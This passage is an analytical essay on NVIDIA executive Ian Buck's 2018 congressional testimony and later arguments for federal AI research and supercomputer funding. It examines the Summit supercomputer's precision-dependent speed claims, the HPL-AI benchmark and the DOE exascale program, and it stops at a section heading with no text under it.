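# Ian Buck's public arguments for federal supercomputing and AI research funding

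## What Buck asked Congress to fund in 2018

Ian Buck is a computer scientist who runs NVIDIA's data-center computing business. He created CUDA, the software platform that lets programmers use NVIDIA's graphics chips for general calculation. Since 2018 he has publicly argued that the US government should build faster supercomputers and fund more artificial intelligence research. NVIDIA sells processors for both purposes, so he is in part arguing for public spending on his own company's products.

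Buck earned a bachelor's degree at Princeton and a doctorate at Stanford, both in computer science. At Stanford he led the development of Brook, a programming language for using graphics chips for work other than graphics. The programmer wrote one small routine, and the chip applied it to a long stream of data, many items at a time. Buck joined NVIDIA in 2004, and CUDA turned the same idea into a commercial product. By February 2018 he was vice president and general manager of accelerated computing, NVIDIA's name for moving the heaviest calculations from general-purpose processors to graphics chips. That business had revenue of over $2 billion a year, according to the biography attached to his statement to Congress (Buck, 2018, in *NVIDIA Testimony*). He is now vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, according to NVIDIA's *Ian Buck*. "Hyperscale" refers to the very large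 data centers of companies like Google and Amazon.

### The machines

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA released its first in 1999 for games, where every dot on the screen needs its own arithmetic many times a second. An ordinary processor runs a few long chains of instructions fast, whereas a GPU runs thousands of short ones side by side. Much of the computing in science and AI can be divided this way. A neural network is a program made up largely of layers of adjustable numbers. To train one, a computer repeatedly passes examples through the layers, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits a GPU well.

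A supercomputer connects thousands of processors over a fast network so that they can all work on one problem. Several of the largest public supercomputers in the United States are at the Department of Energy's (DOE) 17 national laboratories. Engineers measure their speed in arithmetic operations per second. A petaflops is a million billion operations per second (10^15), and an exaflops is a billion billion (10^18). "Exascale" means at least one exaflops, by convention in double precision, which uses 64-bit numbers and is the standard for scientific simulation. No computer had reached that speed when Buck testified. The usual test is Linpack, in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations in double precision. The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by their Linpack scores. Most AI work can use shorter, less exact numbers, which the same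 chips can process faster. A machine's AI speed can therefore be several times its double-precision speed, so the two figures should not be compared directly.

### The argument as Buck made it

On 14 February 2018 Buck testified before the House Subcommittee on Information Technology, at the first of three hearings on AI. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech, and Oren Etzioni, head of the nonprofit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also testified. In the official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), Hurd said the series aimed to learn what it would take for the United States to remain the world leader in AI. His subcommittee oversaw how agencies used technology but did not write their budgets, so its members could only press for the money Buck requested.

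In his written statement, Buck asked Congress to increase research funding through agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He added, "We also need faster supercomputers, which are essential for AI research." Solving a big problem with AI, he wrote, takes massive amounts of data and computing, as well as talented data scientists. He wrote that the US government had funded the first neural network and, through DARPA, the competitions that started the self-driving car. But other governments were now "aggressively raising their research funding", while US government research had been "relatively flat".

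Buck said nothing more about funding supercomputers than that sentence. He didn't specify a speed, site or cost. He also didn't list the DOE among the agencies to fund, although it runs the kind of machine he had in mind. He had just told the members that America's fastest supercomputer, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, used 18,000 NVIDIA GPUs. A brief that NVIDIA later published on the testimony repeats the call to fund the three research agencies but omits the supercomputers. Supercomputers became much more prominent in his arguments after Oak Ridge opened its next machine, Summit, that June.

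His other two recommendations were that every major federal agency should adopt AI and recruit people who understand it, and that the government should open its data to researchers and pay to organize it. Most of the examples in his statement support the first of these. PayPal had halved its fraud rate with AI, General Electric was saving $5 million a year per plant by predicting when gas turbines would need repair, and Google had cut the cost of cooling its data centers by about 40 percent. (When he spoke, Buck left out the word "cooling", which makes the saving sound much larger than it was.) These companies were applying methods that already worked, so their results are decent evidence that an agency losing money to fraud should try the same thing, but they are hardly relevant to whether Congress should pay for research.

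### Who paid for the early work

Buck dated the first neural network to 1950 when he spoke and to "the 1950s" in writing, and cited no source either time. The written version is safer, because the US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early and famous neural network, toward the end of that decade. DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are easier to date, since they took place in 2004, 2005 and 2007. But Buck called the early grant "the reason we have neural networks today", which leaves out half a century of other people's work, and he credited American leadership in autonomous vehicles to the DARPA races without considering any other cause.

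Buck's own career would have been a better example. In July 2025, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave a talk to the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF. His slides, *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation* (Dally, 2025), trace NVIDIA's technology back through university projects on parallel computing to a DARPA-funded machine at Caltech in 1983. The entry for 2001 is a "Streaming Supercomputer" project, marked "DOE Funded", with Brook and GPU computing under it. Buck's move to NVIDIA in 2004 and CUDA in 2006 follow.

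Dally's chronology is not neutral, because he was also arguing for federal research money and works for the same company as Buck. But it is more specific than Buck's examples. The DOE paid for university research that produced a programming language and trained someone who knew how to build the next one, and NVIDIA hired that person. This is good evidence for the premise that government money came first. Because the money went to research and training, the example supports university grants more than the purchase of large computers.

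### Whether US funding was "relatively flat"

Buck gave no figures for this claim. He did not say when the flat period began, whether he had adjusted for inflation, or whether he meant AI research or federal research in general. Funding could have been flat on some of these readings and not on others.

The other witnesses largely agreed with Buck and were no more exact. Khosrowshahi (2018) complained in his written statement, *Testimony of Dr Amir Khosrowshahi*, that federal funding was "not keeping pace with the rest of the industrialized world". That is a weaker claim than Buck's, since American spending could rise every year and still fall behind. Etzioni told the members that China was investing billions, according to its recently published plan, but added that he didn't know the exact numbers. Buck, Khosrowshahi and Etzioni all compared countries, but none gave the members a series of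 budgets that would let anyone check the comparison.

The White House had recently proposed a fiscal 2019 budget that would have cut nondefense research and development by more than 19 percent, according to Nextgov's report on the hearing, *More Money, Fewer Rules Could Help AI Grow, Experts Say* (2018). The NSF would have lost roughly a third of its funding, according to *Lawmakers worry US losing its edge artificial intelligence*, an article on the website of Rep. Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. A proposed cut is not evidence about past spending, though, and Congress can ignore it.

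In the same article, James Kurose, who ran the NSF's computer science directorate, said that budget limits had kept the agency from funding $174 million of promising AI research the year before. Kurose had an agency to defend, and "promising" was the agency's own judgment. But if the NSF had good proposals it couldn't afford, more money would have funded more research, whether the budget had been flat, rising or falling. That supports the first half of Buck's request, but his claim about the trend is still unsupported.

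### From research grants to supercomputers

The second half of Buck's request needs separate support, and the main example in his written statement provides very little. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network to recognize objects using a million images. Training took about a week on two NVIDIA processors, and Buck wrote that it would have taken nearly a year without them. Krizhevsky won a competition against researchers who had spent their careers writing such systems by hand, and Buck called the moment "the Big Bang of modern AI".

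This example is an excellent argument for GPUs and a good one for research grants, since it shows what one student could do with a modest amount of equipment. The student was in Canada, however, so the example can't show what American grants achieve. It also doesn't make the case for supercomputers, because the student used only two processors and the Oak Ridge machine had nine thousand times as many.

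By 2018 the work had arguably outgrown its beginnings. Buck said that teaching a computer to recognize vehicles reliably takes about 100 million images, a hundred times what Krizhevsky used. He also said that GPU systems had already cut that job from months to about a day, and that Google, Facebook and Netflix were running their services on thousands of GPUs. Companies were plainly buying the computing they needed without help from Congress. Researchers in universities and public laboratories, who couldn't spend as much as Google, might go without. A case for public supercomputers could start there, but Buck did not make that case in 2018.

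At one point Buck came close to saying the opposite, telling the members that AI was a remarkably open technology and that anyone could "rent an AI supercomputer in the cloud for as little as $3". It would be unfair to make too much of this, because he was returning to an earlier question about how to bring more kinds of people into the field, and was talking about getting started, not about frontier research. But he used "supercomputer" loosely that afternoon, for both a short, cheap rental and the largest scientific instrument at Oak Ridge. A listener who took the two for the same thing might well have wondered why the government needed to build any.

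### Research with "less of a commercial application"

Buck gave his best reason for public money when Hurd asked the witnesses what kind of basic research the government should fund, not in his prepared statement. He first suggested work on how bias gets into data, then distinguished the research companies would do anyway from the research they would not. "Industry will tackle a lot of the neural network design," he said, and some of the smartest people in the world were doing it, but largely for consumer uses such as speech recognition, translation and self-driving vehicles. The use of AI in climate and weather simulation, healthcare and drug discovery was still at an early stage, and he described this as an area with "less of a commercial application but obviously really important to this country". Computational scientists at the DOE laboratories were beginning to look at how AI could assist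 a simulation or make it more accurate, and he said that encouragement "and, of course, funding" would be welcome.

This is the standard economic argument for public research, and it doesn't depend on China or the budget trend. A company pays for research when it expects to sell the result. A better climate model benefits nearly everyone but is hard to charge for, so private firms will do too little of the work even if its total value is enormous. The argument also supports funding the national laboratories, because the large simulations run there. In this answer Buck asked for money for the scientists and said nothing about new machines, but his argument supports funding machines much more directly than the example of Krizhevsky's two processors did.

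It fits his climate example well, but drug discovery less well. Drug discovery is a large commercial industry whose firms have a strong incentive to pay for methods that find drugs faster, so a public program would have to aim at what they neglect, such as the underlying biology or diseases with few paying patients. Buck didn't distinguish between these cases, though he had perhaps a minute to answer.

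Etzioni said there was a great deal of basic research that Google, Intel and Facebook would not do. When Hurd asked for examples, he offered common sense, language understanding, and systems that learn from less training data. The last example fits poorly with Buck's emphasis on computing, since a system that needs less data probably needs less computing too. Isbell wanted research on AI systems that last for decades and learn as they go, and otherwise advised Congress to trust the NSF's own list. Khosrowshahi asked for silicon-level research (optical, analog, quantum and low-power computing) and mentioned that hardware innovation is what Intel does. Buck and Khosrowshahi both identified public needs close to their companies' products. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but the two academic computer scientists, who had no chips to sell, did not list hardware.

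### How much money

Robin Kelly, the Illinois Democrat who was the subcommittee's ranking member, said it was easy to say that the government should invest, and asked the witnesses how much per year they had in mind for the science agencies. Buck gave no figure. Etzioni said that none of them was a budget expert, then suggested "much more than China". Khosrowshahi also said he didn't know the exact numbers, but he put the NSF's funding in the billions and roughly compared $3 billion with $6 billion, saying the extra $3 billion would be "hugely effective" in spurring AI innovation.

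Buck asked Congress for more funding but did not name an amount. His request was broadly similar to that of Intel's Khosrowshahi, who also wanted NSF money for universities and open government data but put more weight on training a workforce and helping displaced workers. Only Buck asked for supercomputers. They differed more on international competition. Buck closed by warning that the country must not let others overtake it, while Khosrowshahi wrote in his statement that AI policy is "not a zero sum game" and that good policies in several countries can reinforce each other.

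### NVIDIA's interest

*Intel, NVIDIA Call for Government Support of AI* (Feldman, 2018), an article on the TOP500 website, described NVIDIA as the dominant provider of AI hardware and Intel as aspiring to that position. More money for AI research would therefore have reached NVIDIA through the GPUs that grant-holders bought and through any supercomputer the DOE built with them. Buck was open about NVIDIA's interest. He introduced himself by his job, and his statement repeatedly mentions the company's processors. NVIDIA was more explicit in its brief, which describes the testimony as a chance to "help shape the policies" on AI and uses the word "lobbying" for the part about data and research money.

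House rules also required Buck to list any federal grants or contracts since January 2015 that related to the subject of the hearing. The searchable text of his form is badly garbled, but it appears to name the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, in connection with a cooperative research and development agreement, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the military and intelligence services. No amounts are legible. Even if they were, they would be a poor measure of what NVIDIA stood to gain from the policy, which was future sales.

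### Risk and human-level AI

Buck attached no safety conditions to the funding he requested. On the morning of the hearing, Axios' *Tech industry aims to reassure Congress on AI* (2018) reported that he planned to present AI as little more than the latest evolution of modern statistics, good enough at recognizing patterns but decades away from human-like intelligence. "The sooner we get started, the sooner we can reap the benefits," he told the reporter.

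At the hearing, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked each witness how far AI was from passing the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell that it isn't human. Khosrowshahi said more than twenty years. Etzioni thought a machine would pass much sooner, because he believed the test mostly measures human gullibility, and put true human-level intelligence at 20 or 25 years and beyond. Buck agreed with his fellow witnesses and said the question was "equivalent to worrying about the overpopulation of Mars at this moment". When Massie pressed him for a number, he answered, "Oh, decades." Etzioni (2018) had already credited a version of the Mars comparison to the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*.

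Buck did take some nearer problems seriously, and he spoke at length about bias, which he attributed to the data rather than the technique. He recommended that developers record each step of a system's training so that they could later trace the source of a wrong judgment. He treated this as good practice for data scientists and did not suggest that Congress make it a condition of federal funding. Etzioni was just as dismissive of science fiction and just as worried about losing ground to China, but he proposed that every AI system have an off switch and that the government regulate particular applications, such as cars and toys, but not research.

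## The Summit supercomputer as Buck's main example

Four months after Buck told Congress that the country needed faster supercomputers, the DOE opened Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It replaced Titan, the machine with 18,000 NVIDIA GPUs that he had mentioned at the hearing. Buck wrote about Summit when it opened on 8 June 2018, commented on it when it topped the TOP500 list later that month, and published an article about it a year later. Summit has since been retired, so its results can be compared with what he wrote.

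### The machine

Summit had 4,608 nodes, or servers, each with two IBM processors and six NVIDIA V100 GPUs, for a total of 27,648 GPUs. Its peak speed, the rate it would reach if every chip did arithmetic without pause, was 200 petaflops in double precision. According to a fact sheet from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF, 2018), the part of the laboratory that ran Summit, the machine filled 5,600 square feet and needed 4,000 gallons of cooling water a minute to remove about 13 megawatts of heat. WikiChip Fuse's *ORNL's 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World's Fastest* put the cost at roughly $200 million.

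In his launch post, which the trade site insideHPC quoted, Buck wrote that Summit could perform "more than three exaops, or three billion billion calculations per second", and that GPUs supplied 95 percent of its computing power. *Summit System Overview* (Papatheodore, 2018) lists each GPU's double-precision speed as 7 teraflops (trillion operations per second), so together the GPUs supply about 194 of the machine's 200 petaflops, or 97 percent. That agrees with Buck's figure, given how rounded the inputs are. A scientist whose program ran only on ordinary processors could therefore use about a twentieth of the machine, so the government's purchase was worthwhile only if people rewrote their software for it.

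### "The path forward"

When the new TOP500 list came out on 25 June, an NVIDIA press release (2018) quoted Buck as saying that it "clearly shows that GPUs are the path forward for supercomputing" now that Moore's Law had ended. Moore's Law is the engineer Gordon Moore's observation, first made in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, later about every two years. For decades smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so ordinary processors ran the same software faster. In the mid-2000s those speed gains mostly stopped because the chips would have overheated, and later shrinking the transistors became slower and more expensive. Designers who can't make each calculation much faster can still build chips that do more calculations at once, as GPUs do.

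"Ended" is too strong. Jack Dongarra, who created Linpack and helps compile the TOP500, was still writing of the "protracted sunset of Moore's Law" seven years later (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*). But Buck's argument doesn't depend on Moore's Law having stopped completely, and the list did support it. NVIDIA GPUs were in five of the seven fastest machines and 17 of the 20 most energy-efficient ones. By NVIDIA's own count, which Feldman reported, they also supplied 56 percent of the computing speed added to the list.

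Summit's improvement on Titan is weaker evidence. Oak Ridge's Atchley (2018) credited Summit with seven times Titan's performance for only slightly more power, 8.8 megawatts against 8.2. Titan also had a GPU in every node, so the comparison shows that GPUs had improved but is little evidence of how they compared with other designs. Some of those designs did well. Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, later scored over 400 petaflops on Linpack, nearly three times Summit's best, and Dongarra (2026) has described a newer machine, LineShine, built on processors with 304 cores each. GPUs have still mostly outperformed other designs, though not always NVIDIA's GPUs. The three fastest machines in a recent table from the HPCG benchmark use accelerators from AMD and Intel.

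Buck's statement is about which kind of supercomputer to buy. It bears on public spending only indirectly, in a way Buck did not spell out. A laboratory that can no longer count on ordinary processors getting faster has to pay for a new design and for the programmers to use it.

### Eight times faster, or a hundred

In the launch post, Buck called Summit "more than 100 times faster than Titan". The laboratory put the figure at eight times in its announcement the same day (McCorkle, 2018, *ORNL launches Summit Supercomputer*). The figures differ because they measure calculations at different levels of numerical precision.

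Double precision uses 64 bits per number and keeps about 16 significant digits. Half precision uses 16 bits and keeps about three, so it rounds 1,000.2 to 1,000, and its largest value is 65,504. The V100 had special circuits, called Tensor Cores, that multiplied small tables of half-precision numbers and added the products in 32 bits to limit the rounding error. Using numbers of different lengths in one calculation is called mixed precision. *Harnessing GPU Tensor Cores for Fast FP16 Arithmetic* (Haidar, Tomov and colleagues, 2018) lists the V100's top speed as 112 teraflops with Tensor Cores, 16 times its 7 teraflops in double precision.

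| Comparison | Titan | Summit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-precision peak | 27 petaflops | 200 petaflops | 7.4 |
| Linpack score (Summit's best) | 17.6 petaflops | 148.6 petaflops | 8.4 |
| Titan's double-precision peak against Summit's mixed-precision peak | 27 petaflops | 3,300 petaflops | 122 |

Only the last row gives a figure above 100, and it compares two different kinds of arithmetic. Titan had no Tensor Cores, but its GPUs handled 32-bit numbers faster than 64-bit ones, so a fair comparison of AI speed would give a figure lower than 122. Buck wrote "exaops" and gave 200 petaflops as the speed for high-precision simulation, so an expert could work out that he had compared different kinds of arithmetic. HotHardware's *ORNL Summit Reclaims Supercomputing Crown For America With 27,648 NVIDIA Volta GPUs* repeated the hundredfold figure and linked it to mixed precision. A member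 of Congress reading "100 times faster" would probably have thought that scientists could finish the same work in a hundredth of the time.

In slides, Papatheodore predicted that applications would run five to ten times faster on Summit than on Titan. One team of nuclear physicists got a 15-fold speedup. *Record-Breaking Exascale Application Selected as Gordon Bell Finalist* (Feldman, 2018) reports a 25-fold speedup for an Oak Ridge genomics team that had reworked its program specifically to use the Tensor Cores. That is a very large gain for one generation of machine, and Buck could have cited it without any qualification about precision.

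### The 2019 test

A year later Buck announced that the world's fastest supercomputer "just got almost three times faster", in *World's Fastest Supercomputer Triples Its Performance Record* (2019). The higher figure came from a new test NVIDIA had run on the same machine. The test, HPL-AI, solves the same kind of equations as Linpack but does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits. Summit scored 445 petaflops on it, compared with 148.6 on ordinary Linpack, and solved a system of just over 10 million equations in 26 minutes instead of 77.

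The times follow from the speeds. Solving *n* equations this way takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, which for 10 million equations is 6.7 × 10²⁰.

- At 148.6 petaflops, that takes about 4,490 seconds, or 75 minutes.
- At 445 petaflops, it takes about 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes.

The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported exactly those times for the run. Buck's times are slightly longer and fit a system of about 10.1 million equations. The tripled speed and the shorter time are therefore the same result. Testers calculate the 445 petaflops by dividing the number of operations Linpack would have needed by the time the new method took, so the figure doesn't measure how many operations the chips actually performed per second.

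That score was only about 13 percent of the 3.3 exaops in the launch publicity, whereas Summit reached 74 percent of its double-precision peak on Linpack. Haidar and colleagues had measured one cause on a single chip. The Tensor Cores ran at about 35 teraflops instead of 85 on the long, thin tables of numbers that the method produces, because the chip spent so much of its time fetching data.

### How rough arithmetic gives an accurate answer

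An answer accurate to only three digits is useless for most engineering. HPL-AI recovers double-precision accuracy with iterative refinement, a technique from the 1940s. To illustrate, suppose a crude computer solves the single equation 7*x* = 10 using 0.14 for one seventh.

1. The first answer is 10 × 0.14 = 1.4.
2. The computer checks it accurately. 7 × 1.4 is 9.8, so the answer falls short by 0.2.
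3. It converts the shortfall into a correction with the same crude number, 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028, and adds it to get 1.428.
4. It checks again, finds a shortfall of 0.004, and corrects the answer to 1.42856.

The true value is 1.428571..., and each round cuts the error by a factor of 50. The errors shrink because the check is accurate, even though the crude number never improves.

With 10 million equations, the step that corresponds to finding "one seventh" is splitting the table of coefficients into two triangular tables, which make the system easy to solve. The split accounts for nearly all of the *n*³ work, and the computer does it once, mostly in 16 bits. Each check and correction takes a multiple of *n*² operations, more than a million times fewer than the split, so the computer can use 64 bits there without adding much time. The Next Platform reported that Summit spent 92 percent of the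 time on 16-bit arithmetic and less than 1 percent on 64-bit.

The corrections don't always shrink. In some systems, a tiny error in the coefficients produces a huge error in the answer, so the first step is too crude for the method to work. Haidar and colleagues give a limit of about 10,000 on this magnification for the simple version of the method, and about 100 million for a sturdier version like the one in HPL-AI. The technique also mainly suits dense systems, in which most of the coefficients are not zero. Still, Dongarra's team used it to speed up equation solvers from engineering by 1.7 to 4 times, according to The Next Platform.

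Buck presented HPL-AI as a guide to how a supercomputer "might handle mixed-precision workloads such as large-scale AI", but it is a poor one because it trains no neural network. It is much better evidence that circuits built for AI can speed up ordinary simulation, which was most of what the DOE's laboratories did. Dongarra's group, not NVIDIA, came up with the benchmark, though The Next Platform pointed out that it would give NVIDIA an advantage until AMD and Intel built similar circuits. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has since criticized this type of test because a chip maker can roughly double the score by halving the precision, while the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy (Lockwood, in *HPL-MxP*). The organizers now require at least 16 bits of precision.

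Buck told Feldman in 2018 that the benefits of one chip for simulation, AI and graphics far outweighed those of specialized chips. That was true of the V100, which was very good at both kinds of arithmetic. NVIDIA has since shifted the balance between the two. Dongarra and Luszczek note that its Blackwell chips are slower in 64-bit arithmetic than the Hopper chips before them.

### Speed records and discoveries

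Buck's 2019 article also cited Summit's role in science, noting that five of the six finalists for the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high-performance computing, had used it. OLCF's *Five Gordon Bell Finalists Credit Summit for Vanguard Computational Science* (2018) confirms the count. The teams worked on genes, earthquakes, extreme weather, electron microscopy and the lifetime of the neutron. But the prize rewards ambitious computing, which tends to happen on the newest and largest machines, so the world's fastest supercomputer should be expected to do well.

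The weather project, which shared the prize with the genomics team, shows that a speed record can be far from a discovery. Five of its 12 members came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one from Oak Ridge and six from NVIDIA, according to Berkeley Lab's *Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge National Labs Share 2018 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2018). They trained a neural network to mark tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can cause floods) in a climate simulation's output. The training reached 1.13 exaflops in half precision on 4,560 of Summit's nodes.

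The team's slides, *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (Kurth, Treichler and colleagues, 2018), report the network's accuracy as the area that both it and the reference labels marked, divided by the area that either marked. The best score was about 73 percent. The score was about 55 percent at large scale, when the network saw more than 1,500 examples between adjustments, and a run on 27,360 GPUs must have been well into that range. The labels came from older programs with fixed rules, such as a threshold for the movement of water vapor, so the network was learning to imitate a method that climate scientists already had. The slides draw conclusions about computing but none about the climate.

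The project did produce a tool for finding storms in huge simulations. Three years later, Harris wrote in *An Engineer Recalls How AI Broke the Exascale Barrier* that improved versions were available to any climate scientist and did in an hour what used to take weeks. Harris was writing for NVIDIA, where Kurth by then worked, but a faster way to find storms is plainly useful. Buck had told Congress that companies would neglect this kind of work. In this case, a company supplied half the team for work on a publicly funded computer, and it had its own reasons for wanting a record on its chips.

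Buck's other examples are weaker support for supercomputers. He wrote that Tensor Cores made Oak Ridge's fusion simulations 3.5 times faster. He named no program or publication, though the figure is consistent with what Dongarra's team measured. The other two examples were a Dow Chemical network that identified new molecules and a University of Texas network that found geological faults in seismic images. He didn't say that either used Summit, and he credited the Texas work to "an NVIDIA GPU", in the singular.

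### What Summit had produced by 2024

Oak Ridge had planned to shut Summit down in 2023 but kept it running for another year because scientists still wanted to use it and it was still the fourth-fastest machine in the country. It closed on 15 November 2024. By then it had given researchers over 200 million node-hours (one node running for one hour) in almost six years, according to ORNL's *Users of Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gather for 20th annual meeting* (2024). That is more than four-fifths of the time its nodes could have run. Summit's $200 million purchase price works out to about a dollar per node-hour before electricity and staff, which is cheap for a server with six V100s.

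In 2018 Buck said that the new AI supercomputers would help "find cures for disease and develop new forms of energy". Six years is too short for a fair test of that, and the results so far are predictions and partial explanations that researchers still have to test or build on. In fusion, simulations on Summit suggested that a ripple in the magnetic field could disperse the runaway electrons that threaten a reactor (ORNL's *Reining in runaway electrons*). In medicine, a University of Tennessee team produced the first simulations to reproduce the main shape that cyclosporine A takes in water. The drug is unusual because it is a large molecule that can pass through cell membranes, and knowing how it does so might help chemists design others like it.

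OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024) picked the drug study and four others from the final year's 108 projects, so the sample is biased in Summit's favor. But some of the five clearly needed a machine of this size. Bart Ripperda of the University of Toronto, whose team predicted the radiation from merging black holes, said that the simulations required a thousand times the resolution of existing ones and were "only feasible when using thousands of GPUs". More research grants would not have helped much without a computer that could run the simulations.

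Companies also used Summit. Whisper Aero, a start-up designing a quiet electric aircraft, said that the faster simulations cut its development cycle by more than 20 percent. OLCF's *Forging Fusion* (2025) describes how Type One Energy, a fusion company, used Summit to model turbulence in its planned reactor because the work far exceeded the capacity of its own computers. Both companies had commercial reasons to do the research, so they don't fit Buck's argument that government should fund what industry won't. They better support the argument he had not made to Congress, that people without Google's budget should have access to a very large machine.

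## Federal budgets and the exascale program after the testimony

In his next speeches in Washington, Buck talked about using AI and said little about paying for research. In October 2018 he opened GTC DC, the Washington edition of NVIDIA's GPU Technology Conference, before more than 2,000 developers, entrepreneurs and federal employees. His examples included self-driving cars, medical images and mortgages, according to Caulfield's *We're Now in the Age of AI, NVIDIA's Ian Buck Says*. One demonstration mapped 145 million home loans to show where borrowers might be in trouble, so that lenders could offer to refinance. Caulfield mentions a $325 million investment in Summit and a similar machine called Sierra, but does not attribute any remarks about Summit to Buck.

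At the November 2019 conference, Buck announced that the US Postal Service would install NVIDIA systems at 200 mail-processing sites. He said the challenge was to take AI "from innovation to actually applying AI". Caulfield's *Special Delivery* also covers hospitals, phone networks, cars and robots, but not the national laboratories or exascale computing. Both accounts are company summaries of hour-long talks, so Buck may have mentioned public supercomputers in passing, but they were clearly not his main subject. He did discuss supercomputing at an industry event in California that year, but he was talking about companies' data centers. According to NVIDIA, he described training AI as the ultimate challenge for high-performance computing.

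Shortly before the 2019 keynote, Buck had suggested on NVIDIA's podcast that the argument over money was settled. "We have the mandate and budget," he said, and the next job was to help agencies use AI for tasks such as predicting equipment failures and managing the power grid (Merritt, *The Buck Starts Here*). He had also told Congress in 2018 that every major agency should adopt AI. But the podcast remarks were closer to a sales pitch, because the Postal Service was buying NVIDIA's chips, while a research grant might or might not pay for them.

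### "Literally billions of dollars"

Buck said on the podcast that federal planners had "gotten the message for sure". He cited executive orders and the work of the White House science office, and said that "literally billions of dollars are being invested".

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies that fund research to make AI a priority. The order provided no new money, which only Congress can appropriate.

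Whether the investment came to billions depends on what Buck was counting. For fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019, the DOE requested $119 million for AI and $809 million for exascale computing, according to HPCwire's *Trump's 2020 Budget Spares DOE-Funded HPC but Slams NSF and NIH* (2019). DARPA had announced a multiyear campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programs. The total easily reaches billions if it covers several agencies and years, or if it includes supercomputers. Buck named no program or period, so his figure is as hard to check as his 2018 claim that research funding was "relatively flat".

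His account of the planners was too generous in one respect, because the same White House budget proposed cuts to the NSF and the NIH, two of the three agencies he had asked Congress to fund, as HPCwire's headline indicates. The next year's request for all federal research and development was 8.8 percent below what Congress had just provided, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020). Computing did much better than other fields. The Department of Energy's *FY 2021 SC Funding by Congressional Control* shows a proposed cut of about 17 percent to its Office of Science, but a slight increase for that office's computing program, from $980 million to $988 million.

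The administration strongly supported the supercomputers, which Buck covered in one sentence of his written testimony, and its support began before he testified. On 12 February 2018, two days before the hearing, the White House requested $636 million for the DOE's exascale effort, according to HPCwire's *Exascale USA* (2018). Annual funding for the main research project within the Office of Science had already risen from $164 million in fiscal 2017 to $205 million in 2018, and it reached $233 million in 2019 (Department of Energy's *FY 2017 2019 SC Funding Summary*). Buck's testimony may have encouraged members of Congress to keep funding the program, but it can't explain why they began.

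### What an exascale computer required

Around 2008, researchers who studied how to build an exascale computer concluded that it might be impossible, mainly because the machine would need too much electricity. Lori Diachin, who directed the Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project, said on the department's *Direct Current* podcast that a machine based on the designs of the time would have needed about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. The department asked manufacturers to build one that used 20 megawatts, a fiftieth as much.

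Al Geist, the project's chief technology officer, gave GPUs much of the credit for closing that gap. He estimated that they did about ten times as much computing as ordinary chips for the same energy, and that putting several in each node brought another factor of ten. They also made the machines easier to program. An exascale computer has to do about a billion things at once, but a GPU applies each instruction to roughly a thousand pieces of data, so programmers had far fewer separate tasks to coordinate. The remaining problem was that, with so many parts, something is always broken. The manufacturers designed the machines to detect a failed part, stop using it and carry on. Geist's account is useful support for Buck's 2018 statement that GPUs were "the path forward", because it comes from the buyer's side.

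The project paid for research, software and training, and cost $1.8 billion over seven years from 2016. The computers cost about $600 million each on top of that, so the project and three computers together cost about $3.6 billion. The computers are also expensive to run. In its *FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023), the Department of Energy proposed raising the budget of Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility from $175 million to $219 million, largely to cover power, maintenance and lease payments for the facility's exascale machine.

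The first machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge, passed an exaflops in 2022. Aurora at Argonne followed in 2023, and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2024. The table compares them with LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the TOP500, using figures from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The last column shows power divided by Linpack speed.

| Machine | Main chips | Linpack (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Megawatts per exaflops |
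|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD processors and GPUs | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| Frontier | AMD processors and GPUs | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Aurora | Intel processors and GPUs | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| LineShine | Chinese processors, no GPUs | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 |

Frontier and El Capitan met the 20-megawatt goal, while Aurora missed it by almost a factor of two. LineShine met it without GPUs, though four years after Frontier. GPUs were therefore a good way to reach exascale but not the only one. They have a larger advantage in the mixed-precision arithmetic that suits AI. El Capitan's score on the mixed-precision test is 9.2 times its Linpack score, compared with 3.6 times for LineShine, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

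Some of the work on these machines is just what Buck had said industry would neglect. NASA wants to land vehicles the size of a two-story house on Mars using rocket engines, because parachutes can't slow anything that heavy. Engineers can't reproduce Martian conditions in a full-scale test on Earth, so they rely on simulation. Ashley Korzun, a NASA aerospace engineer, said on the DOE podcast that some simulations would have to run continuously for nine months or more on the agency's own computers. Exascale machines finish them in days or weeks.

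### Three contracts without NVIDIA

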